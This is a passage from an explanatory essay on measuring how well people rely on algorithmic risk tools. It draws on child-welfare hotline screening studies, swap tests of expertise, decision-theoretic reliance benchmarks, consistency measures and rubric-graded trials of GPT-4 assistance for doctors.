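Suppose a new hotline worker disagrees with the tool on 15% of calls at first and on 30% after some practice. The worker may have learned to notice things the tool misses, or may have stopped trusting it. In both cases, if the tool predicts placement well, most of the new disagreements will count as errors when compared with the placement record.

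Field data can be just as ambiguous. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, staff seemed to consult the score more over time, yet it affected their decisions less and less. The researchers suggest that staff had either learned what they could from the score or come to disregard it, but they cannot tell which from their data. The tool may also have become less accurate.

### Critical use

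Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, propose a standard called critical use, which does not depend on the label. It centres on a person's ability to weigh an AI prediction against knowledge the model lacks. The researchers call it a "process-oriented" kind of appropriate reliance because it concerns how someone reaches a decision.

Kawakami and colleagues accept that researchers can judge reliance against a label that matches both what the model predicts and what the person wants to achieve. They argue that labels in social work, criminal justice and healthcare often don't match both.

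Suppose two workers each dismiss a call with a score of 19, which is high mainly because of one parent's history. The first worker dismisses it because the caller mentioned that this parent moved away last year and no longer sees the child. The second dismisses it because he thinks computers can't judge families. Both decisions get the same grade when checked against the placement record, but only the first worker used the score critically. A worker who listens for evidence against the score, hears none and investigates has also used it critically.

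Using the tool critically does not guarantee a good decision, because the caller could be wrong about the parent. It also takes practice, which real offices may not provide. Before Allegheny's tool launched, staff had a three-hour session on how the model worked and how well it predicted. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that workers there had almost no opportunity to learn to use the tool effectively.

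Kawakami and colleagues ran a randomised online experiment on child-maltreatment screening to find out whether training can help. They gave participants a quick, low-stakes way to practise making decisions with an AI. Novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. When explaining their decisions, participants drew on the case narratives, which the model did not have, to learn when to rely on its predictions.

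The explanations are evidence that participants weighed the AI's predictions against something the AI lacked, as critical use requires. The participants' resemblance to experienced workers is evidence of good decisions only if experienced workers decide well.

It also matters how often a novice and an experienced worker disagree with the tool on the same calls. If each disagrees with it on 30% of calls, but for unrelated reasons, both will disagree with it on the same call only about 9% of the time. The novice would then match the experienced worker's overall rate without having learned to spot the same cases.

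### Experienced workers as a benchmark

In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova compared three groups of Allegheny screeners on 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. Senior screeners had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and 300 after. Junior screeners started after it arrived and had handled at least 300. The researchers classed everyone else as temporary.

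| | Senior | Junior | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 11 | 16 | 49 |
| Share of referrals | 40.7% | 34.1% | 25.2% |
| Average score on screen | 13.3 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Rise in chance of investigation per point of score | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Rise when the displayed score was too low | 13.8 points | 14.8 points | 14.0 points |

The last two rows are in percentage points and adjust for the details of each referral. The last row covers only calls that the tool did not flag for mandatory investigation.

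Senior screeners investigated more often than the other groups at every score. The researchers' estimates imply that, for otherwise similar calls, seniors were about ten percentage points more likely than juniors to investigate at a score of 1, but only about four points more likely at 20. Much of the seniors' apparent independence from the tool therefore comes from being more willing to investigate families it rates as low risk. They may recognise dangers that the tool underrates, or they may be more cautious.

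Temporary screeners' decisions followed the score about as loosely as the seniors' did, so a loose fit alone is not a sign of expertise. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that temporary staff may rely on the score less because they see it less often, while seniors may give more weight to their own judgement.

The senior screeners could also have had harder calls, since supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes give complex cases to experienced screeners. The average scores hardly differ, but a score cannot reflect what a caller says. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good record of which children were maltreated, so they describe their study as one of "patterns in decision-making, not decision quality".

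While a fault made the tool display wrong scores, all three groups investigated more often when the displayed score was too low, and the size of this increase did not differ significantly between them (P = 0.91). So experienced screeners were not measurably better at noticing that a score was too low, at least when the correctly calculated score is the standard.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and novices used an AI to help judge whether a tutor had praised a student appropriately. The novices followed the AI more than the experienced tutors did and were more accurate overall, but they also over-relied on it more when it was wrong. Training them to disagree as often as the experienced tutors might have reduced both their over-reliance and their accuracy.

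Resembling senior staff is weak evidence of quality, because Allegheny's senior screeners learned the job in the same office before the tool existed and may share habits as well as knowledge. Similarly, Haim and Vaithianathan write that less experienced staff in their own county may rely more on the score, but that this would not mean experienced staff are better at predicting risk.

### Do overrides follow the narrative?

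A more direct test is whether people override the tool mainly when the narrative contradicts the score. An evaluator could have independent readers rate the danger in each narrative without seeing the score or the decision. The table shows invented rates of disagreement with the tool for a set of calls in which the narrative contradicts the score half the time.

| | Narrative fits the score | Narrative contradicts the score | All calls |
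|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| After practice, worker A | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| After practice, worker B | 25% | 35% | 30% |

Both workers now disagree with the tool twice as often as before. All of A's new disagreements are on calls where the narrative gives a reason to disagree. B's disagreement rate has risen by 15 points whether or not the narrative gives a reason, as it would if B had become more suspicious of the tool in general.

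However, a worker who ignored the score and decided from the narrative alone would produce a pattern like A's. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found something close to this in Douglas County, Colorado. They analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county chose at random which teams could see a score for the risk of removal within two years. Those teams were supposed to discuss each report before looking at the score.

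The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually explained the difference away by saying that the tool gave too much weight to old records or particular risk factors, or that it lacked context. The researchers never saw caseworkers question a score that matched their own view. They also found no significant association between the scores and the decisions.

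Some of the explanations were also wrong about the tool. One caseworker thought a score was low because the only history was a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. A reason drawn from the narrative can therefore be a rationalisation, which is a problem for any study that relies on written explanations. The decisions may still have been sound, because the team had usually made them from the report before anyone looked at the score.

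These caseworkers don't fit neatly under either learning or distrust. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool, and the teams welcomed scores that confirmed their decisions. They seem to have given the score weight only when it agreed with their own judgment. The caseworkers also found mid-scale scores uninformative, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". An analyst who converts every score into a recommendation would record disagreements on calls where the caseworkers didn't think the tool had recommended anything.

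Researchers could distinguish critical use of the score from ignoring it by randomly pairing the same narrative with a high or a low score, and the same score with a worrying or a reassuring narrative. People who weigh the two against each other should respond to both, at least in the less clear-cut cases. People who have stopped paying attention to the tool will respond only to the narrative. The experiment would not show whether people interpret the narrative correctly. They might, for example, be too quick to dismiss reports from divorcing parents.

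### Do overrides predict harm outside the tool's label?

To check whether people interpret the narrative correctly, an evaluator needs some evidence of what happened to the children. Grimon and Mills compared hospital visits among children whom teams had left alone. An evaluator could do the same for overrides by looking at high-scoring calls that workers dismissed.

Suppose a county randomly assigns high-scoring calls to workers who have practised with the tool and workers who have not, and each group dismisses 300 calls. If 30 of the children in the calls dismissed by the practised workers are later injured, compared with 45 in the other group, the practised workers were probably better at recognising which families were safe. If the figures are about the same, practice has not visibly improved their choices.

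The county would have to assign the calls at random because supervisors may otherwise give the hardest ones to the screeners they trust most. The comparison is also clearest when both groups dismiss the same number of calls. Allegheny's senior screeners dismiss fewer calls than juniors, so a lower injury rate among the children whose calls they dismissed could reflect greater caution rather than better judgement.

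### Swapping decisions between matching cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, offer a test that does not require random assignment. It checks whether experts' decisions contain information about the outcome that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data. It works as follows:

1. Find pairs of past cases that look the same to the model, or as nearly the same as possible.
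2. Count the errors in the real decisions, judged by the recorded outcome.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each case gets the decision the expert made about the other. On tails, leave them alone. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, starting from the real decisions each time. The researchers did it 1,000 times.
5. Work out how often the shuffled decisions had fewer errors than the real ones, settling ties at random. This share is, in effect, the P value.

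Suppose two families have identical records, and a hotline worker investigates the first and dismisses the second. The first child later enters foster care and the second does not, so both decisions match the label, and swapping them would make both wrong. If the worker knew nothing beyond the records, the reverse decisions would have been just as likely, so over many pairs, swaps would remove errors about as often as they added them. If swaps mostly add errors, the worker must have known something relevant that the records did not contain.

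Alur and colleagues tried the test on emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract at three American hospitals. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, rates patients from 0 to 23 using nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. It does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

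The doctors did poorly by ordinary accuracy, at 55%. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of these outcomes. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been 60% accurate and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with 99% for the doctors.

The swap test gave a more favourable result. Of the 1,808 pairs the researchers formed, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 66 and removed them in four. In the rest it would have made no difference, because the two patients had the same outcome or received the same decision. Some pairs did not match exactly, but the 1,000 closest did, and among those the split was 42 to two. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, each of those 44 pairs would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least that favourable to the doctors would be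 less than one in a billion.

The result also does not depend on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary admission, because any swap that changes the number of errors either adds one of each kind or removes one of each kind. An evaluator can therefore run the test without choosing a weight such as w in the Dane County analysis.

### What the swap test would show about practice

The test could help explain workers' growing disagreement with the tool on the hotline. The tool gives matching calls the same score, so a worker who investigates one and dismisses the other must disagree with any recommendation based on that score in one case. Suppose that before practice, swapping a worker's decisions within each pair would add errors in 12 pairs and remove them in eight. After practice, the worker treats more matching calls differently, and swaps would change the number of errors in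 40 pairs. If they would add errors in 32 of those pairs and remove them in eight, that would suggest the worker had learned something relevant. A split of 22 to 18 would suggest that the new disagreements were mostly noise.

A worker can distrust the tool and still pass, because the test measures only what the worker knows about the cases. Passing doesn't mean the worker's overrides are right more often than the tool. The emergency doctors had useful information, but they still admitted many patients who didn't need to stay. Alur and colleagues take this as a reason to combine doctors' judgement with the score rather than replace that judgement.

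Matching families at the hotline would also be difficult, because the tool in Douglas County used 460 predictors and few families would match on all of them. An evaluator could instead pair families with the same score, but then a worker might pass the test just by using the recorded history better than the tool does. Both decisions in a pair should also come from the same worker. If supervisors send the most worrying calls to senior screeners, who investigate more often anyway, an evaluator who mixed workers could credit the screeners with the supervisors' knowledge.

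The larger difficulty is that the test requires an outcome to score decisions against. In the earlier 1,000-case example, the tool predicts the placement label perfectly, so two cases that look the same to it always have the same label. Swapping the worker's decisions between two such cases would never change the number of errors. The test would show no sign of expertise, even though the worker correctly overrode the tool 140 times.

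The test can also indicate expertise where there is none. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for decisions that affect the outcome. Suppose a worker has 100 pairs of matching families and tosses a coin to decide which family in each pair to investigate. Suppose also that one investigation in ten leads to a placement and no child enters foster care without an investigation. Swapping the two decisions in each pair would then add errors in ten pairs and remove none, so the worker would pass the test without knowing anything about the families.

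This was less of a problem in the emergency study, because a specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed an urgent procedure, and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. But if being in hospital makes such a procedure more likely, some of the 66 pairs may reflect the admission itself rather than what the doctor knew.

Using hospital injuries as the outcome on the hotline could create the opposite error. If a worker correctly picks the child in danger and the visit prevents an injury, neither child in the pair is injured, and the swap makes no difference. If visits prevented injuries often enough, even a worker who chose at random would appear to do worse than chance, because injuries would occur mainly among the children nobody visited.

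## What can be measured about the way a decision is made?

A process measure assesses how someone reached a decision rather than how the case turned out. For example, it should distinguish a hotline worker who tosses a coin and happens to be right from one who carefully weighs a family's history against what the caller says but dismisses a call about a child who later comes to harm. The standard of critical use concerns process in this sense, and researchers have tried several other approaches.

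### Judging a decision by its result

People find it hard to ignore the result when they judge a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. When the operation succeeded, the students gave the physician's decision to operate an average of 0.85. When the man died, they gave it −0.05, although the physician had known the same things in both cases.

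On length of life alone, the operation was the better choice. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, operating gives an average of 13.8 more years (0.92 × 15), compared with 10 years without it.

This is outcome bias, which means letting the result affect a judgement of the decision when the result adds nothing to what the reviewer already knows about the decision's quality. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. They found the bias again, even among participants who said results should not count.

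Results are sometimes fair evidence of how well a decision was made. Baron and Hershey point out that a reviewer who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a bad result as a hint that there were warning signs. Results from many similar decisions also show the odds. Luck therefore affects an accuracy score averaged over thousands of hotline calls much less than it affects a review of one call, though averaging doesn't remove a label's systematic errors. Allegheny's reviews of critical incidents are more exposed to outcome bias, because the reviewers know from the start that the case ended badly.

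### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

To take luck out of the score, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. This ideal decision-maker knows how often the tool and the person are right on each kind of case, but not the answer to the case at hand. Each decision earns a payoff, such as one point for a correct answer. The method uses four average payoffs:

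- Actual payoff: what the person earns with the tool's help.
- Rational baseline (R0): what someone would earn by always following the tool or always following the person's own first answer, whichever is better.
- Rational benchmark (R): what the ideal decision-maker would earn by choosing between those two answers case by case.
- Mis-reliant benchmark (Rm): what the ideal decision-maker would earn if forced to follow the tool as often as the person did, but free to choose on which cases.

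The shortfall from the ideal then splits into two parts:

Reliance loss = (R − Rm) ÷ (R − R0)

Discrimination loss = (Rm − actual payoff) ÷ (R − R0)

Reliance loss comes from following the tool too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

Suppose a hotline worker and the tool disagree on 100 calls of two kinds. The example leaves out calls on which they agree, because those add the same amount to every payoff. The figures are invented.

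| Kind of call | Calls | Tool right | Worker's first answer right | Worker followed the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long family record, nothing new from the caller | 60 | 48 | 12 | 50 |
| Caller has new information | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Always following the tool would give 58 correct decisions, so R0 is 58. The ideal decision-maker would follow the tool on the 60 calls with long records and the worker on the other 40, and would get 48 + 30 = 78 right. The worker followed the tool on 70 calls, ten more than the ideal. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the tool 70 times would get 73 right. If the worker couldn't tell good advice from bad within each kind of call, the worker would get 62 right.

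The reliance loss is (78 − 73) ÷ 20, or 25%, and the discrimination loss is (73 − 62) ÷ 20, or 55%. Telling this worker to trust the tool less would recover at most five of the 16 lost decisions. The worker would recover more by learning to recognise which calls contain new information.

The usual count of over-reliance gives a different result because it includes all 25 calls on which the worker followed wrong advice. Ten of those calls had long records, and the tool was right on four out of five calls of that kind. Following it on those ten was the better choice, even though the advice turned out to be wrong.

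Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal, but this hurt their performance very little, and nearly all of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of finding complementary performance.

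The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. An ideal decision-maker fitted to a dataset with only one case of each kind has in effect seen every answer, so bad luck again counts as a mistake. The researchers used this generous version for their main results and reached the same conclusions with a stricter one that groups similar cases. The method also assumes the person chooses between two answers, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates.

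A larger problem for the hotline is that calculating any payoff requires knowing the correct answer. The paper's worked example uses re-arrest as that answer. Suppose the table above shows the true danger to each child, but the evaluator has only the placement record. If the tool has learnt the record's errors, the record might agree with the tool on 30, rather than ten, of the 40 calls with new information. Always following the tool would then score 78, and no ideal decision-maker could do better. The worker who followed it on 70% of the calls would appear to rely on it too little, despite relying on it too much by the true standard. R and R0 would also be equal, so both formulas would divide by zero.

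### The value of unused information

A person may do worse than the ideal because they overlook something useful. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure how much a piece of information could add to what someone's decisions already reflect:

Value of the information = R(decisions and information) − R(decisions alone)

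Here R is the best average payoff an ideal decision-maker could get using the information in the brackets. Suppose an ideal analyst who sees only a worker's decisions could judge 80 calls in 100 correctly, and one who also knows whether the caller has seen the child could judge 86. Knowing that fact adds six correct judgements per 100, so the worker is not making full use of it. A gain near zero would mean either that the fact is irrelevant or that the worker already takes it into account. The same formula can show how much a person's judgement adds to a tool's prediction.

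The researchers tested the measure on 421 people, who guessed the prices of 12 houses and then revised their guesses after seeing an estimate from one of two almost equally accurate AIs. One AI used two features that the researchers had disguised so participants couldn't interpret them. By the measure, its estimates added about twice as much information to people's own guesses as the other AI's. Yet participants' average error fell by nearly the same amount with either AI (6.2 and 6.0 percentage points). When the screen highlighted the features that gave the AI information people had not used, errors fell by 6.9 points with the more informative AI and 5.3 with the other. The experiment is a proof of concept, because the researchers built the information gap into it.

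They also analysed existing data on fake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information about which videos were fake, while people's own judgements contained about 15%. Judgements that people made with the AI's help contained only about 30%, so people left much of the AI's information unused.

These calculations also need a correct outcome, but it can differ from the one the tool was trained on. In a demonstration with chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues used blood test results as the outcome. Each of five AI models added information to the radiologists' written reports, and vice versa. A blood test can't repeat an error made in reading the image, so it is a better check than another radiologist's opinion. An evaluator of the hotline could use hospital injuries in a similar way, with the weaknesses already described.

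*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that the approach covers only information that researchers have observed. It would miss a caller's tone of voice unless someone had recorded it. Free text is now easier to include. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains a language model to find and explain useful signals in text that a decision-maker has not yet used.

### The weight people give to each factor

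Another approach is to estimate what influences a decision and by how much. The lens model, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work in the mid-twentieth century, does this with regression. Researchers collect a person's judgements on many cases and estimate how much each recorded fact changes them. They then estimate how much each fact predicts the outcome, and compare the two sets of weights. If the person's knowledge beyond the recorded facts adds nothing, then:

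Correlation between judgements and outcomes = predictability of the outcome × consistency of the person × match between the weights

With values of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the correlation is 0.43. If the person applied the same weights with perfect consistency, it would be 0.54. An evaluator can estimate the person's weights and consistency without outcome data, but the other quantities depend on the label. Cheng and Chouldechova measured one such weight, the link between the hotline score and the chance of an investigation.

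A tool can change these weights as well as people's estimates of risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an online experiment with 2,140 lay people, designed to separate the two effects. One task was about whether to detain defendants before trial, and the other was about whether to reject applications for government home-improvement loans. Within each task, the researchers randomly chose who saw a tool's risk score, and who made decisions and who only estimated the risk. They used different people for decisions and estimates because asking the same person for both would have made everyone think about risk, even without the tool. They then took the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the risk that decision-makers perceived.

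| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk of defendants | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Defendants detained | 44.5% | 42.1% |
| Average perceived risk of loan applicants | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Loan applicants rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |

For loans, people who saw the tool thought applicants were much less risky, and their estimates were more accurate, but they rejected about as many applicants as people who didn't see it. They were more cautious at every level of risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the tool and an 18.8% chance with it. In a simulation where the tool changed only people's estimates of risk, the rejection rate fell to 14.9%. When it also changed how they used those estimates, the rate was 23.2%.

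In the bail task, the tool made people more sensitive to differences in risk. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points for one at 60%. In the simulation, this change in weights raised accuracy from 57.7% to 60.4%, measured by whether defendants would be arrested or miss a court date. It also widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 points. The whole gain in accuracy came from giving more weight to risk. That gain alone doesn't show that the tool improved people's decisions, because accuracy leaves out the defendant's liberty, an omitted payoff.

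The bail result may partly reflect the method. The researchers compared decisions with a group's average estimate of risk, and individual estimates vary around that average. If the tool brought individual estimates closer together, decisions would follow the average more closely even if nobody gave risk more weight. This explanation is less likely for the loan result, where rejections rose at every level of perceived risk. Judges and loan officers may also respond differently from lay people.

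The experiment shows that a tool can shift the balance between risk and other aims without any legislature deciding that it should. This shift is not necessarily a mistake, because the data can't show how much weight risk should get.

### Consistency

An evaluator can test whether different workers treat the same call alike, or whether one worker gives the same answer twice, without knowing what happened to the child. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

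Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two workers read the same 100 calls, each investigates 30, and they agree on 80. If each had chosen 30 at random, they would have agreed on about 58, because 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Disagreement between two workers limits how accurate they can be on average. When they give different answers to a yes-or-no question with one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of such questions, their average error rate must be at least 10%. This is one of the few facts about target accuracy that an evaluator can establish without a label, though it assumes that both workers had the same information and were trying to answer the same question.

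Workers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Two workers who copied the tool in the 1,000-case example would have a kappa of 1 and be wrong about the same 160 children. A tool can make an office more consistent simply because everyone sees the same score. Training people to follow a shared rule has the same effect, even if the rule is bad.

In Allegheny, senior screeners were more likely than junior screeners to investigate low-scoring calls, so a family's chance of a visit seems to depend partly on which screener takes the call. Giving several screeners the same recorded call would show how much of that gap comes from the screeners and how much from differences in the calls they receive.

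Another problem with testing one person twice is that they may remember their first answer. In Baron and Hershey's experiment, many students said they remembered their rating of an earlier, nearly identical case and repeated it. A worker who repeats a remembered decision will look more consistent than they are, so the evaluator needs to separate the two tests by a long gap or many other cases.

### Expert review of the reasoning

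Experts can also read a person's reasoning and mark it against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. This method suits decisions with several reasonable answers. For example, a doctor who finds a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung might order an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to return, or repeat scans if the patient has a short life expectancy.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, used rubrics to test whether GPT-4 helps doctors with decisions like this. For each of five written cases, a panel of five experts revised a rubric over several rounds until they agreed on it. The rubric gave points for every answer the panel considered reasonable. The researchers then randomly assigned 92 doctors to use their usual resources with or without GPT-4.

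Doctors with GPT-4 scored an average of 43.0 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for doctors without it. After adjustment, the difference was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). These scores have no pass mark, because no doctor would be expected to cover everything in the rubric. Two graders marked each case without knowing which group the doctor was in. They agreed on 82% of cases and discussed the rest. Kappa was 0.80 overall but ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 across cases.

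Good agreement between graders shows that they applied the rubric in much the same way, not that the rubric rewards good decisions. Graders didn't penalize wrong answers, so a doctor who listed many options could outscore one who chose the best option and stopped. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may explain the gain. The published version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, includes an analysis adjusted for length, but this adjustment can't show whether doctors thought of more themselves or took more from GPT-4.

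GPT-4 alone scored 43.7, almost the same as the doctors who used it. Those doctors scored higher than the doctors who didn't use it, but this could reflect GPT-4's reasoning more than their own. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which suggests that they did more than copy its answers.

An earlier trial by the same group, in which fifty doctors worked on diagnosis, had a different result. The rubric included how the doctors handled evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the two trials' results could differ because of the tasks, the information available or the scoring. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in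 Large Language Models* notes that researchers usually write a new rubric for each study, so a score of 76% in one trial can't be compared with 43% in another.

Graders may also agree least on whether an answer applied the evidence properly, which matters most for judging reasoning. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians marked an AI model's answers against 1,296 criteria. Their average kappa was 0.81 overall, but individual physicians' kappas ranged from only 0.48 to 0.69 on the use of evidence.

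A rubric for the hotline might give points for asking whether the caller has seen the child, or for noticing that a high score comes from old records. Graders would not need the placement record, and they should not know what happened to the child, since that could cause outcome bias. But their grades would depend on the views of the experts who wrote the rubric. If those experts all assumed that separated parents usually exaggerate, a worker who took such a parent seriously would lose points. Graders would also see only the reasons a worker writes down, which may be rationalisations.

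### Why trust and satisfaction are poor substitutes

Asking people how much they trust or like a tool is easier than using any of these methods. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether the answers predict how well people decide. Participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether the fat content was above a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI explained its advice either by showing similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. People noticed the AI's mistakes more often when they saw similar meals, but they preferred the lists of ingredients and trusted them more.

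The preference also depended on the task. When people had to predict the AI's answer instead of making the decision themselves, they preferred and trusted the similar meals. A satisfaction survey from a demonstration of a tool may therefore be a poor guide to how people will feel when they use it for real decisions.

A newer experiment by Cohen and colleagues found a similar mismatch with confidence. They asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation of that answer.

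| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

Ratings can match performance, but accuracy data is needed to tell when they do. In the same researchers' experiment with law-school admission questions, the AI-written explanations that produced the highest accuracy also got the highest ratings for trust, clarity and understanding. But people rated the AI's probabilities slightly higher for trust than explanations written by experts (4.00 against 3.80), although they answered less accurately with the probabilities (47.0% against 55.5%).

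More trust is also not always better. For example, the worker in the 1,000-case example would do worse by copying the tool. Ratings can still show whether people are willing to use a tool at all.

People's accounts of their own reasoning are also unreliable. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants who saw the tool's risk scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not, even though risk influenced their decisions more.
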